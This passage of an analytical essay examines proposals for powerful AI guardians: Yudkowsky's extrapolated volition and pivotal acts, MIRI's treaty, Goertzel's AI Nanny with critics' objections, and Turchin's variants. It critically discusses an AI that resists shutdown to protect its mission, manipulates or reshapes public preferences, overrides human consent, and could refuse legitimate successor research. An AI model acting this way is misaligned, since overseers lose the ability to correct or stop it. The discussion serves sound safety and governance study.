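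The AI would predict how billions of people would develop and influence one another, and then look for strong agreement. A clear, strong preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would call a programmer or shut down. Two days after writing this proposal, Yudkowsky decided that the weighting rules might make the first version too hard to replace. He wanted that version mainly to work out what humanity would choose to replace it with.

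He gives the design seven aims:

- defend humans, their future and the better side of human nature
- let morality keep improving, since we may look like barbarians to our descendants
- spare humanity from regretting the programmers' choices for ever
- avoid hijacking humanity's destiny
- give people no motive to fight over the starting design
- keep humanity ultimately in charge of its own future
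- help people

Much of this list comes from his fear that the programmers would be wrong. They would get no larger vote than anyone else. If people's extrapolated wishes were against living under extrapolated wishes, the system would replace itself or shut down.

Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to explain why people wouldn't need to fight over the design. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who have the skill to build a Friendly AI and are afraid of getting it wrong. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they look for advice that they would also accept from him. Yudkowsky thinks they would settle on extrapolating the wishes of the whole world, since each side expects that wiser people would agree with it.

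This argument works only for builders who already suspect they might be wrong. A government that expected to lose power under humanity's extrapolated wishes would still have a reason to stop the project, however fair the procedure was. Hibbard predicted that the United States would take over any small group that succeeded. He gave the example of George Davida, a professor whose work on encryption the government tried to suppress in 1977. He also noted that if people's wishes failed to converge and the AI shut down, other builders would carry on with different designs. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute meant to take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how it would enforce its design without them.

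Yudkowsky's claim that humanity would stay in charge depends on a gradual move to direct voting. The AI could override people until they grew wise enough to choose what they would still want on reflection, and from then on their votes would decide matters.

Extrapolated volition also drops the Sysop's guarantee against coercion. Yudkowsky had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest touch without consent, but by 2004 he was no longer sure. He refused to include a bill of rights, saying that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also rejected a system that followed each person's wishes separately, arguing that a collective system could later choose to become an individual one, but not the reverse.

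He admits that this is a gamble. If 80% of people remained selfish even after extrapolation, they might take away the votes of the other 20%. They might also let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, an abuse he had expected a Sysop to stop.

One possible safeguard is a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the AI off. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", Yudkowsky writes. The programmers might also try up to three definitions of what humanity wants, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). These restrictions would limit the programmers' power to steer the result, but only one person, whom they chose, could refuse it on humanity's behalf. Once that person approved, nobody could stop the AI unless it concluded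 that humanity wanted it to stop.

### Whether hypothetical agreement is enough

Suppose 70% of people vote to keep eating meat. The AI predicts that 95% would consider it a crime if they knew more about animals' minds and had fifty years to reflect, so it closes the slaughterhouses. When a farmer who loses his livelihood asks why he should accept this, the AI tells him he would agree if he knew more.

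Fred can open box B and find the diamond, but the farmer can't check a prediction about himself in fifty years. If a short explanation would persuade him, the AI could give it and get his actual consent. It needs hypothetical consent only when the wiser farmer is too different from the present one to persuade him, and then nobody can check whether the wiser farmer would consent. Later gratitude wouldn't confirm the prediction, because people who grow up without slaughterhouses would probably approve of closing them even if the prediction had been wrong.

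The AI could give the farmer a better reason, that animals suffer, but that reason doesn't depend on his real or hypothetical consent. If the AI could reliably predict that wiser people would agree, that might be evidence that the reason is sound. Agreement among doctors is likewise evidence that a treatment works, but they still need a conscious patient's permission to give it.

Yudkowsky accepts much of this for dealings between humans. He says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, which might predict far better. He says the system would have "no moral authority" and nobody would have to change their opinions to match it. He offers it as emergency help and as a fair way for programmers to behave,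 which is a more modest claim than saying that people have consented to it.

His best reply to a demand for actual consent is that if Americans in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have questioned abolition itself. Giving people in 1800 a veto would have locked in their prejudices. But the changes came about because people argued, voted and fought, and opponents could respond at every stage. An AI that acted on a prediction of how the argument would end would deny opponents that chance.

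Hypothetical agreement is therefore more useful for limiting a guardian than for authorising it. A guardian could reasonably hold back from doing something people had asked for but would soon regret, at least until they had heard why. Imposing something they had understood and refused is much harder to justify. Goertzel's later rule for the AI Nanny, that it should avoid results a strong majority would oppose if they knew of them beforehand, stays closer to people's actual wishes.

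### From human values to one limited task

Yudkowsky later asked much less of the first powerful AI. A "pivotal act" is a single act that decisively improves humanity's prospects, in this case by stopping anyone else from building a dangerous AI. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022) gives the formal definition, an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky says he is no longer talking about aligning a superintelligence with exact human values and wants an AI that can carry out one pivotal task without killing everyone.

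If the guardian had only a limited task, its builders would not have to predict the wishes of billions of people, and people could keep governing themselves afterwards. But even a narrow task can require enormous power. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes Yudkowsky's statement in *AGI Ruin* that nothing able to stop every rival AI "is passively safe in virtue of its weakness". The guardian might have to outmatch every government that wanted its own AI, and nobody outside the project would have agreed to the task.

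Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI risk, argued that merely planning such an act does harm. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) accepts that advanced AI could cause human extinction and that if other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AI. But he denies that the first careful project should therefore shut down the others by force. He argues that well before that point, it could show its new capabilities to neutral and influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

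Critch expects a project with such a plan to attract staff who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions would refuse to work with it, and as it grew, its own staff would begin to distrust one another. They would feel pressure to act before competitors could defend themselves. Staff who left would tell rival companies about the plan, and those companies would fear for their safety, race harder and take more risks.

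Critch doesn't object to humanity having an emergency way to shut down runaway AI, but he thinks AI developers should not plan or build it. In his second post, he suggests that many states and institutions could each make part of the change, so that no single group tries to alter the whole world at once. He admits this would take a lot of difficult coordination.

In a comment on Critch's second post, Yudkowsky asks who would run such a system, what would happen to countries that refused monitoring, and whether the authority in charge would stay friendly to its citizens. He thinks a proposal sounds less frightening when its details are vague. The criticism is fair, because spreading the work over many institutions does not remove the coercion. But Critch's version would give more people a chance to object before it was finished.

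Another commenter distinguishes a project that is less likely to cause a disaster itself from one that makes a disaster less likely overall. American regulators prevented harm from faulty COVID-19 tests by blocking tests early in the pandemic, but the lack of testing did more harm. Extra steps might likewise slow the most careful AI project while careless ones continued.

The force of Critch's objection depends partly on how likely disaster is without the plan. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of being first, and its pivotal act would then have a 50% chance of working, so it averts disaster in 5% of cases. If the risk is otherwise 40%, the plan reduces it to 38%. But if rivals rush in response and the risk in the remaining cases rises to 43%, the total is about 41%, which is worse than having no plan. If the risk was 95% from the start, the plan could do no net harm, because even certain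 disaster in all the other cases would leave the total at 95%. People who expect disaster by default will therefore worry less about provoking a race.

### An international halt

Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI, now call for governments to stop the race to superintelligence. The website of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which affirms the need for "urgent, coordinated, and sustained international action" to prevent superintelligence. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous AI development until it could proceed safely.

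According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models using more than 10²⁵ operations each. Countries would have to move any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities, and inspectors from both leading countries would have to approve the larger permitted training runs.

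This is close to the relinquishment that Yudkowsky called impossible in 2001, and even Hibbard thought in 2003 that nobody could enforce a ban. Governments now have hardware they can control. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them on machines from a single supplier, ASML. Hibbard's draft had relied on the same kind of bottleneck, along with embedded inspectors and a body like the IAEA. Yudkowsky's worry about the lone hacker still applies, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous AI needs, so the agreement also restricts some research.

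Governments would consent to this arrangement, and they could amend it, or leave with 12 months' notice. But the council governing it would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and MIRI says this might never change. Countries that never joined could face sanctions, and military action as a last resort, if they tried to build a superintelligence. The same council would judge whether the force was justified.

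## Goertzel's AI Nanny: a temporary guardian that delays superintelligence

MIRI's agreement would rely on governments to delay superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Ben Goertzel wanted a similar delay but thought governments were too slow to enforce one, so he proposed having an AI enforce it. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AI that would delay the Singularity, the point at which machines far more intelligent than people transform the world. His academic version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

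Goertzel came to the idea after finding fault with the alternatives. Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained relinquishment", or giving up only selected lines of research, but Goertzel doubted that regulators could enforce such selective limits. Joy wanted to give up much more. Goertzel answered that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than follow its example. He thought Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would need astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science, whereas a series of moderate ones might be enough for human-level AI, assemblers and new organisms, in which case these dangers would arrive long before Friendly AI.

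Goertzel didn't much like his own proposal. He described himself as a rebel who hated bosses and said the idea of a Nanny irritated him. He compared it to government, which he also found odious but thought necessary once people had dangerous technologies.

### The design

The Nanny would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can. Goertzel imagines it somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to powerful worldwide surveillance systems, online and in physical places. It would control a very large number of robots and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and other buildings.

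The Nanny would choose whatever actions it calculated would best achieve an explicit set of goals. Its builders would program in seven:

- keep its original goals
- avoid increasing its own general intelligence quickly
- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers
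- prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals
- avoid doing anything with a result that a strong majority of people would oppose, if they knew about it beforehand
- stay open to suggestions from intelligent, thoughtful people that it may be misinterpreting its goals

Goertzel calls this a simplified sketch of a class of systems, so it would be unfair to treat every phrase as final. But better wording wouldn't remove some of the difficulties, because they come from the combination of goals. He calls some goals "mandates" and others "strong inhibitions", and he doesn't rank them.

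The Nanny would get much of its power from the machines it controlled. After Althaus (2011) shared the proposal on the forum LessWrong in *LINK*, one commenter remarked that anyone with so many robots and connected systems would need only mildly intelligent software to do a lot of good. Even small mistakes in that software could also do a lot of harm.

Goertzel expected surveillance technology to arrive for ordinary commercial and political reasons. He cited David Brin's prediction in *The Transparent Society* that everyone will soon be able to see what everyone else is doing. That society would be very different from one in which a single machine sees everybody. To have the transparency Brin predicted, people would also need to be able to watch the Nanny.

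### Five premises

Goertzel rests his case on five premises:

- People can't practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
- As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
- Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and prevent disasters.
- A Nanny is significantly easier to create than a technology that would very probably bring about a good Singularity.
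- A permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable.

The last premise is, as Goertzel says, a value judgement. He considers the other four factual claims that are likely but not certain. Someone who rejects the value judgement could still want a Nanny but would have no reason to limit it to 200 years. The 2012 paper allows for this, since its Nanny could either delay the Singularity or forestall it "eternally".

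Goertzel illustrates the growing power of small groups by asking what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists could do if they joined terrorists who wanted to destroy modern civilisation. He sees no obvious reason for such an alliance, but thinks it could do far more damage in a couple of decades than in 2011. A treaty between governments would not deter such a group, which helps explain why he wanted a guardian that watched individuals as well as states.

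The claim that nobody can halt technology is harder to reconcile with Goertzel's plan. He says one way to install a Nanny is for the most powerful governments to cooperate more closely than they do today. But governments that could agree to hand the world's surveillance and robots to a machine could perhaps agree to stop building dangerous AI instead. Goertzel's best reply would be that they could agree to stop but could not catch everyone who cheated. His argument would then depend mainly on how hard cheating is to detect.

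The premises also leave out a comparison that the conclusion needs, because a Nanny could be easier to build than a Friendly superintelligence and still be more dangerous than having neither. In his reply to critics, Goertzel recognises that the project would carry risks and says that people should judge it against the alternatives, but he doesn't estimate the risks of either.

### Whether a Nanny is easier to build

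Goertzel defends the fourth premise by arguing that a Friendly superintelligence must keep its goals while it repeatedly rewrites itself into something far more intelligent. He thinks this raises very difficult philosophical and technical problems, and that creating a mind massively more intelligent than one's own involves uncertainty that nobody can remove. A Nanny would not radically modify itself, so he regards building one as "merely" a very difficult, very large science and engineering project. He thought people could do it in a couple of decades if they tried as hard as the Manhattan Project scientists.

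Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most of the same problems as building a Friendly superintelligence. Several people who replied to Althaus on LessWrong made similar arguments. One wrote that anyone who could program suitable goals into a smarter-than-human AI must already have worked out how to state human morality in full. Vladimir Nesov thought a Nanny might even be harder to build than Friendly AI, because its builders would face the usual problems and also have to make it carry out one specific wish.

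A commenter called jimrandomh explained how a Nanny's goals could go wrong even if it never rewrote itself. The definitions it used to make sense of the world would change as the world did. The goal of ending "involuntary human death" is fairly clear today, but after a century of mind uploading, the Nanny would have to decide whether deleting one of a person's five copies counts as a death, and whether a copy that has merged with an AI is still human. Its builders could not foresee all these cases, and an instruction to keep its original goals doesn't specify how to interpret them in new situations.

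The table compares the main problems that the builders of each system would face.

| Problem | Nanny | Friendly superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping its goals through radical self-improvement | Mostly avoided | Must solve |
| Stating goals that are safe for a system in control of the world | Must solve | Must solve |
| Applying those goals sensibly as the world changes | Must solve for up to 200 years | Must solve indefinitely |
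| Accepting good corrections and resisting bad ones | Must solve | Must solve, at least early on |
| Choosing a safe and more intelligent successor | Must solve | Not needed |

Goertzel is right that limiting self-improvement removes a hard problem. It may be the hardest, in which case a Nanny could still be easier to build overall. But his argument requires the Nanny to be significantly easier, and he gives little reason to think the remaining problems are small. He concedes that nobody can specify the Nanny's goals precisely, which he calls "a tough problem, without a perfect solution".

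He also says that the difficulty depends on the kind of AGI. He thought it would be fairly manageable for a system with explicit goals, such as OpenCog, the AGI design he was working on, and he expected the first AGI to be of this kind. He thought it might be much harder for a system that closely imitated the brain, if its designers did not understand well how it represented things. Today's leading AI systems are closer to the harder case, because they acquire their behaviour through training and their developers only partly understand their inner workings.

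Will Newsome, another LessWrong commenter, suggested that people on the forum tended to picture an AGI as a program that optimises something, while Goertzel pictured one that was partly like a person. A sensible person would usually understand the purpose of even a poorly worded instruction. This picture of AGI may explain much of Goertzel's confidence, but it fits his own design badly, since the Nanny would rationally calculate how best to achieve a list of programmed goals.

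### Chalmers's reply

In *The Singularity*, a 2012 reply to commentators on his earlier article, the philosopher David Chalmers raises an objection that would apply even if Goertzel's fourth premise were true. Goertzel compares the Nanny with a Friendly superintelligence, but the Nanny's immediate competitor would be an ordinary AI that nobody had made safe. Chalmers argues that a Nanny is certainly much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time the Nanny reaches one level of intelligence, an ordinary AI will probably have reached the next and made the Nanny obsolete.

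Suppose ordinary AI advances one level a year and turning an AI into a Nanny takes two extra years. By the time a level-5 Nanny is ready, rivals will have level-7 AIs. The Nanny's builders could stay ahead only if they started with a lead of more than two years or could slow everyone else. A lead that long would be hard to get. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, expected "significantly less" than 16 years between the first human-level AI and a Singularity.

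Chalmers considers whether a worldwide project with far more resources than any other could solve the problem. He doubts that such coordination is feasible and calls the risks enormous. He warns that if one group broke away before the Nanny was complete, the result might be worse than if nobody had tried. He doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that the project would already have linked the world's cameras, robots and factories, so the first AI to outwit the unfinished Nanny could take over all of them.

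Even so, Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration. His objection is weaker if most of the work of building a Nanny is setting up the surveillance and robots, because governments could do that before anyone had an AGI. But governments would then run a worldwide surveillance network for years with no Nanny to restrain them.

### As far above humans as humans are above apes

Goertzel calls the Nanny "mildly superhuman", which is fair compared with what may be possible. Chalmers defines far-greater-than-human intelligence as intelligence as far above the most intelligent humans as humans are above a mouse. In his 2015 review, Goertzel agreed that the AIs people eventually build will probably differ from humans by a gap of that kind, which is much larger than the gap between humans and the Nanny would be.

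To the people an AI Nanny governs, though, a gap like the one between humans and apes would be enormous. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but no chimpanzee can follow an argument about forestry policy, let alone change the policy. Every species of great ape apart from humans is endangered, and their survival depends largely on human decisions.

When people asked how the Nanny would notice someone building an AI more intelligent than itself, Goertzel asked them to imagine a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The supervisor would probably spot anything dangerous. But the comparison doesn't give the same confidence that people could supervise the Nanny. The Nanny is supposed to listen to thoughtful people who think it is misinterpreting its goals, but they might be no more able to judge this than chimps could judge whether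 their supervisor was misinterpreting an employment contract.

Unlike the chimps, people would write the Nanny's goals and could compare its conduct with them. They might notice if it stopped curing diseases. They would find it much harder to judge whether a laboratory it had closed was dangerous, because the evidence might depend on science that only the Nanny understood. A much less intelligent Nanny would be easier to check, but more likely to miss a threat.

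### When the goals collide

Suppose that 40 years after the Nanny takes control, doctors invent a brain implant that reverses dementia and also makes healthy people far more intelligent. In a worldwide vote, 80% of people want it. The Nanny predicts that within ten years, some people with implants will be able to build an AI that the Nanny can't control.

The AI Nanny's goal of ending disease favours the implant. Its goal of preventing threatening technologies requires it to block the implant, but the rule about strong majorities forbids this. It might find a compromise, such as an implant that treats dementia without raising anyone's intelligence. If the two effects are inseparable, it has to decide which goal matters more.

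Goertzel's wording suggests that the Nanny would weigh protecting its mission against following the majority. If its mission always came first, the majority could overrule it only on matters that didn't threaten its control, but if the majority always came first, 80% of people could vote to allow the technology that the Nanny exists to prevent. A Nanny that treated losing control as ten times as bad as defying a strong majority would block any popular technology that it thought had more than a 10% chance of ending its control. If it treated losing control as 1,000 times as bad, the threshold would be 0.1%. The builders would therefore decide how much the public's wishes counted when they chose the weights, and the instruction to keep its original goals would make those weights hard to change later.

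The rule about majorities also has gaps. It forbids certain actions but doesn't cover failures to act, so the Nanny, which would control the robot factories, could simply never make the implants. jimrandomh pointed out that whether people object often depends less on an action than on how someone presents it, which the Nanny could manipulate. It could also take actions too complicated for people to understand, or divide an objectionable plan into steps that each looked innocent. People might also come to trust it so much that they stopped objecting to anything.

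An AI might go further and change the people. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of a machine that must satisfy as many human preferences as possible and does so by altering people's brains until their desires are very easy to meet. The Nanny could likewise respect every majority by changing what people want. A strong majority would oppose this today, so the rule as written should prevent it, provided the Nanny asks people before changing them and describes the change honestly.

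The promise to listen to suggestions is meant to catch such mistakes. jimrandomh called it a "security hole", because it is very hard to make a system open to better interpretations of its goals without also opening it to worse ones. A group that wanted the implant for military purposes could present its request as a correction. He suggested the Nanny might take advice only from an exceptionally good and trustworthy group of people. That would be safer, but most of humanity would have no direct way to correct the Nanny, and somebody would have to choose the group.

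### Handing over power after 200 years

The 200-year period, a length Goertzel chose only for convenience, would give people time to work out what kind of Singularity they wanted. The Nanny would then hand power to a more intelligent AI rather than back to humans or their governments. The Nanny's list of goals doesn't require the new AI to be Friendly, so a Nanny that literally followed the instruction to hand over power might have to give the world to an unsafe AI because the deadline had come.

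If nobody had solved the problem by then, Goertzel suggests, people could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for giving up control. But the original Nanny would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, including the deadline, so someone else would need the power to renew it. Whoever had that power would have great influence as the 200-year deadline approached.

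Developing a successor would also be difficult because, as jimrandomh noted, the better AI would itself be a threatening technology and would take research and prototypes to prepare. Carl Shulman replied that Goertzel probably meant the Nanny to prevent only unauthorised or unsupervised work. This is a sensible reading, but the Nanny would then license research into its own replacement. An overly cautious Nanny could refuse every application while believing it was doing its job.

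Someone asked Goertzel what would happen if people solved the problem after only 20 years. He answered that they would have to wait another 180, but that they wouldn't die in the meantime and would be having a pretty good time. The wording in his list, "within 200 years", would seem to allow an earlier handover. The harm from waiting depends on how well the Nanny had done its other work. If it had failed to end involuntary death, 180 years at the current rate of about 60 million deaths a year would mean nearly 11 billion deaths.

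A long term also gives the Nanny more time to fail. If it has the same small chance each year of going wrong in a way that nobody can reverse, its chance of finishing safely falls with each year added to its term.

| Yearly chance of irreversible failure | Chance of lasting 20 years | Chance of lasting 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% |
| 1% | 82% | 13% |

The risk might fall as people learned how the Nanny behaved, or rise as the world became less like the one its builders knew. jimrandomh thought that limiting an AI's intelligence was a good safeguard for a short period of development and testing, but not for a long period in which the AI controlled the world.

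Richard Kennaway, another commenter, doubted that the arrangement would be temporary. He gave the example of British income tax, which Sir Robert Peel introduced as a temporary measure in 1842. It still expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time. The Nanny's deadline would be part of its goals, which might make it more reliable than a politician's promise. But voters could not replace the Nanny as they can a Parliament that renews a tax they hate.

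### Power without an equal

Omohundro's argument that almost any advanced AI would seek resources and protect itself applies to the Nanny as well as to the Sysop. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise it, he draws on standard microeconomic theory. Extra resources help with nearly any goal, an AI that survives can keep pursuing its goals, and agents that break certain rules of rational choice have weaknesses that others can exploit. An AI that understood this might acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, break into other machines, and improve itself even if its designers never meant it to.

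Goertzel called Omohundro's paper "an instant classic" but said its arguments were mainly evolutionary. In his view, they apply to an AI that must compete for survival with others of roughly equal intelligence and power. The Nanny would have no such competitors, and part of its job would be to prevent any from emerging for 200 years. These arguments would apply to it only if someone got past its defences and built an equally powerful AI, or if it met alien minds.

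An AI with no rivals has little to fear from exploitation, which answers that part of Omohundro's argument but not the part about resources. A person alone on an island still has reason to gather food and avoid falling off a cliff. The Nanny would likewise have reason to collect more computers and sensors, which would help it find hidden laboratories and cure diseases. It would also have reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it couldn't end scarcity if they succeeded.

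Goertzel's list strengthens this tendency because it requires the Nanny to prevent any technology that threatens its ability to pursue its goals. This is an explicit instruction to protect its own power, and it would apply to an off switch. Goertzel could reply that the other goals would restrain the Nanny, and the inhibition against rapid self-improvement probably would do so directly. But that inhibition covers only changes to the Nanny itself, so as written it wouldn't stop the Nanny from building a separate, more intelligent assistant that it expected to obey.

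Goertzel also argued, as Yudkowsky had about the Sysop, that power corrupts humans but does not corrupt every intelligent system. The same reply applies, since an AI can seek power to achieve an unselfish goal.

His answer also determines how much of the world's capability the Nanny needs. He says it would be smarter and more powerful than any human, but a Nanny that outmatched every individual could still lose to the Chinese or American armed forces. To have no equal for 200 years, it would need to outmatch any alliance of states and any AI they built, which in practice means having well over half of the world's capability. Goertzel gives no figure for its computing power or the number of its robots.

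The reply therefore applies only once the Nanny has overcome its rivals. While its builders were still installing it, the Nanny would face competing governments and AI projects, and Goertzel thinks Omohundro's argument applies under such competition.

### Who would install it

When critics said that an AI Nanny would require a world government, Goertzel answered that it would, "sort of". He thought the most powerful governments could conceivably cooperate to install it, or one party could create it and impose it without anyone else's permission. He expected cooperation to become much easier once leaders understood the risks, and believed the world was moving towards greater unity "in fits and starts".

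Goertzel rules out neither cooperation nor acting alone, though only cooperation would involve anyone's consent. Cooperation would give the Nanny a much better claim to people's acceptance, but citizens would still depend on governments that many of them never chose. Acting alone would be quicker, but everyone outside the project would have good reason to see it as a conquest. Critch's warning about pivotal acts applies here too, because rivals who heard of the plan might race to finish first or attack.

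He also considered whether the developers might secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. He replied that if other people suspected this, some would probably capture and torture the developers to get the password for controlling the Nanny, which gave the developers a good reason not to program it that way. But the developers could not easily prove that there was no password, so leaving it out might not make them much safer.

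His second answer is better. He said that an open, international and democratic development process would make a secret override less likely. Many independent inspectors could examine the code and the training. But openness would also show rivals how to build a similar AI without the restraints, and if Chalmers's objection is right, they would finish first.

Critics also asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the Nanny took over, when nobody could undo the mistake. Goertzel's whole answer was "Oops," which is honest but concedes a great deal. Elsewhere in the essay, he said people should get a feel for how the Nanny behaved before giving it too much power. Its builders might start with one city or one kind of threat, and keep the ability to switch it off. Such trials would catch many faults, but they couldn't show how the Nanny would behave once nobody could stop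 it.

Goertzel defends the AI Nanny with Winston Churchill's remark that democracy is the worst form of government apart from all the others that people have tried. The comparison is odd, because one of democracy's main advantages is that voters can remove bad rulers without a war. The nanny metaphor has a similar weakness. A nanny leaves when the children grow up, but parents choose her and can dismiss her at any time, and humanity would have no one in the parents' role.

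### Domination and lasting totalitarianism

Some of Goertzel's readers objected to the political effects the proposal might have long before anyone could build a Nanny. One commented on the essay that "dreams of superhuman patriarchs legitimate the existing structures of oppression." Another expected the elite to develop AI without input from the masses, and thought that even a world government would not make the military and intelligence services open and democratic.

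If people come to believe that only a powerful guardian can save them, governments will find it easier to justify more surveillance now. The first version of the Nanny's network would probably belong to the states and companies that already own the cameras and data centres. Goertzel's appeal to "human nature" makes control look unavoidable, although some of the conflict might come from inequalities that people could reduce. Even if the technological dangers are real, people have reason to be suspicious when the organisations that would run a guardian are also the ones telling them they need it.

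The economist Bryan Caplan argues that past totalitarian regimes were vulnerable when a leader died and a less committed successor took over, and when their people could see that freer countries were richer. A Nanny that served a tyrant, or became one by misinterpreting its goals, would have neither weakness, because it would not die and people would have no country outside its control to compare with their own.

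Bostrom considered this kind of surveillance in his 2019 work on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". He supposes that people might someday invent a technology so destructive and easy to use that civilisation would almost certainly be devastated unless it could stop nearly everyone who tried to use it. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI software looks for signs of forbidden work and alerts human officers. He acknowledges that such a system could entrench a despotic government, and argues only that surveillance on this scale might be worth its dangers if such a technology existed. Goertzel needs the stronger claim that the danger is likely enough to justify building the system beforehand.

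### Turchin's attempts at a safer Nanny

Alexey Turchin, who writes about global risks, agrees with Goertzel that people probably need a temporary way to stop anyone from creating an unsafe superintelligence. He thinks Goertzel's Nanny would itself be superintelligent and hard to control, so he has looked for the simplest and safest AI that could do the job.

One of Turchin's proposals is an "AI police" that uses narrow AI (software that does particular tasks well but lacks general intelligence). It would run a global surveillance state, predict the actions of terrorists and other dangerous people, and stop them in advance. Turchin says that China already has a similar but more limited system for preventing ordinary crime. He expects the worldwide version to come about when the intelligence services of a nuclear superpower use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and then extend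 their control to everyone who might create an unauthorised AGI.

Narrow AI is much less likely to form plans of its own, so this version largely avoids the danger of a Nanny that misinterprets its mission. But people would have to trust the human officials of a spy agency with nearly as much power as Goertzel wanted to give the Nanny. Goertzel at least hoped for an open, international project, whereas Turchin's first step is for one country to gain an advantage over all the others.

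Predicting rare crimes also produces a very large number of false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning to build a dangerous AI. A system that correctly classifies 99.9% of both guilty and innocent people would flag 999 of the guilty and about 8 million innocent people, or about 8,000 innocent people for every guilty one. Further investigation could clear most of the innocent, but it would require either a very large number of investigators or an AI with much better judgement, and such an AI would bring back some of the danger that Turchin wanted to avoid.

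Turchin's other version, in *First human upload as AI Nanny*, would use an uploaded human mind. The upload would work as an operating system for most of the world's computers and watch for terrorists. It could also control robots and speed up medical research. Turchin thinks an upload would be less risky because it would be more like a human. It might understand what people meant by an instruction better than a program with a list of goals would.

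But an uploaded human mind would also have human psychology. Goertzel answered the fear of a corrupt Nanny by arguing that only humans are known to be corrupted by power, and that answer would not apply to an upload. An upload could also be a copy of a brain whose workings its designers poorly understood, which is the kind of system he thought would be hardest to turn into a Nanny.

Turchin notes that uploading is developing slowly, and he considers AI modelled on the brain's structure intrinsically dangerous. He therefore thinks the most plausible human-based Nanny is either a model of how a human mind functions or a group of people assisted by narrow AI. The second option is close to an ordinary security agency with better software. It is the easiest of these guardians to build and understand, but the least likely to keep up with an AI more intelligent than its staff.

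### Goertzel's later views

Goertzel never fully committed to the Nanny. He described the 2011 essay as a "call to brains", meant to get people thinking about the idea and its alternatives, not to urge them to build one. In February 2012, Goertzel and his colleague Joel Pitt wrote in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that probably no one would ever be able to guarantee that an advanced AGI was Friendly. They argued that there were still options besides throttling AGI or plunging recklessly into the unknown. A Nanny is one way of throttling AGI, so Goertzel was already considering a less drastic course.

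By 2015, he was more openly critical of central control. In his review of Bostrom's book, he used the word "elitist" for the idea that a small group might best develop advanced AI in secret. He accepted that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments about the risk of extinction had some logical foundation, but thought both writers often treated a possible disaster as a likely one. He also thought they mistook the dangers of reward-maximising AI for dangers of AI in general. If he is right, there are fewer disasters for the Nanny to prevent, which weakens the case for accepting its risks.

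Goertzel's projects have since moved towards decentralised AI, which is nearly the opposite of a single system that watches everyone and decides what others may build. In 2017 he helped to found SingularityNET, a network with no single owner on which AI programs from many developers can work together. In 2024 SingularityNET joined with two other decentralised technology projects to form the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance.

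Decentralisation addresses the worry about who would hold the Nanny's secret password, since no one group would control the network. It does much less about the young scientists and terrorists in Goertzel's essay, because they could use an open network too and nobody would have clear authority to stop them. Anyone who prefers decentralised AI for safety reasons has to believe either that such attackers are less dangerous than Goertzel thought in 2011 or that many independent defenders could stop them.

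## Multipolar active shields: Drexler's idea without a single leader

The Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future* describes how many independent defenders might stop dangerous attackers without any one of them ruling the rest. Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson, both of the institute, wrote it with the computer scientist Mark Miller. Their chapter on physical threats keeps Drexler's automated defences but drops the leading force he expected to build them.

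The proposal is meant to avoid two traps. In one, called "small kills all", dangerous technology becomes so cheap that a few people can cause vast destruction. Building a nuclear weapon takes a large organisation and special materials, but people might one day print deadly proteins or cells at home. In the other, called "civilization suicide", people respond to this danger by creating a single body to watch and disarm everyone, and that body fails.

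They give several reasons to expect such a failure. Great power attracts people who want to abuse it, and honest officials can be extorted. Countries that fear a world government might also attack before one formed. These points count against the Sysop and the AI Nanny, but they also apply on a smaller scale to whoever runs each part of a multipolar shield. The design therefore has to work even when some operators are corrupt.

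### How the shields would check one another

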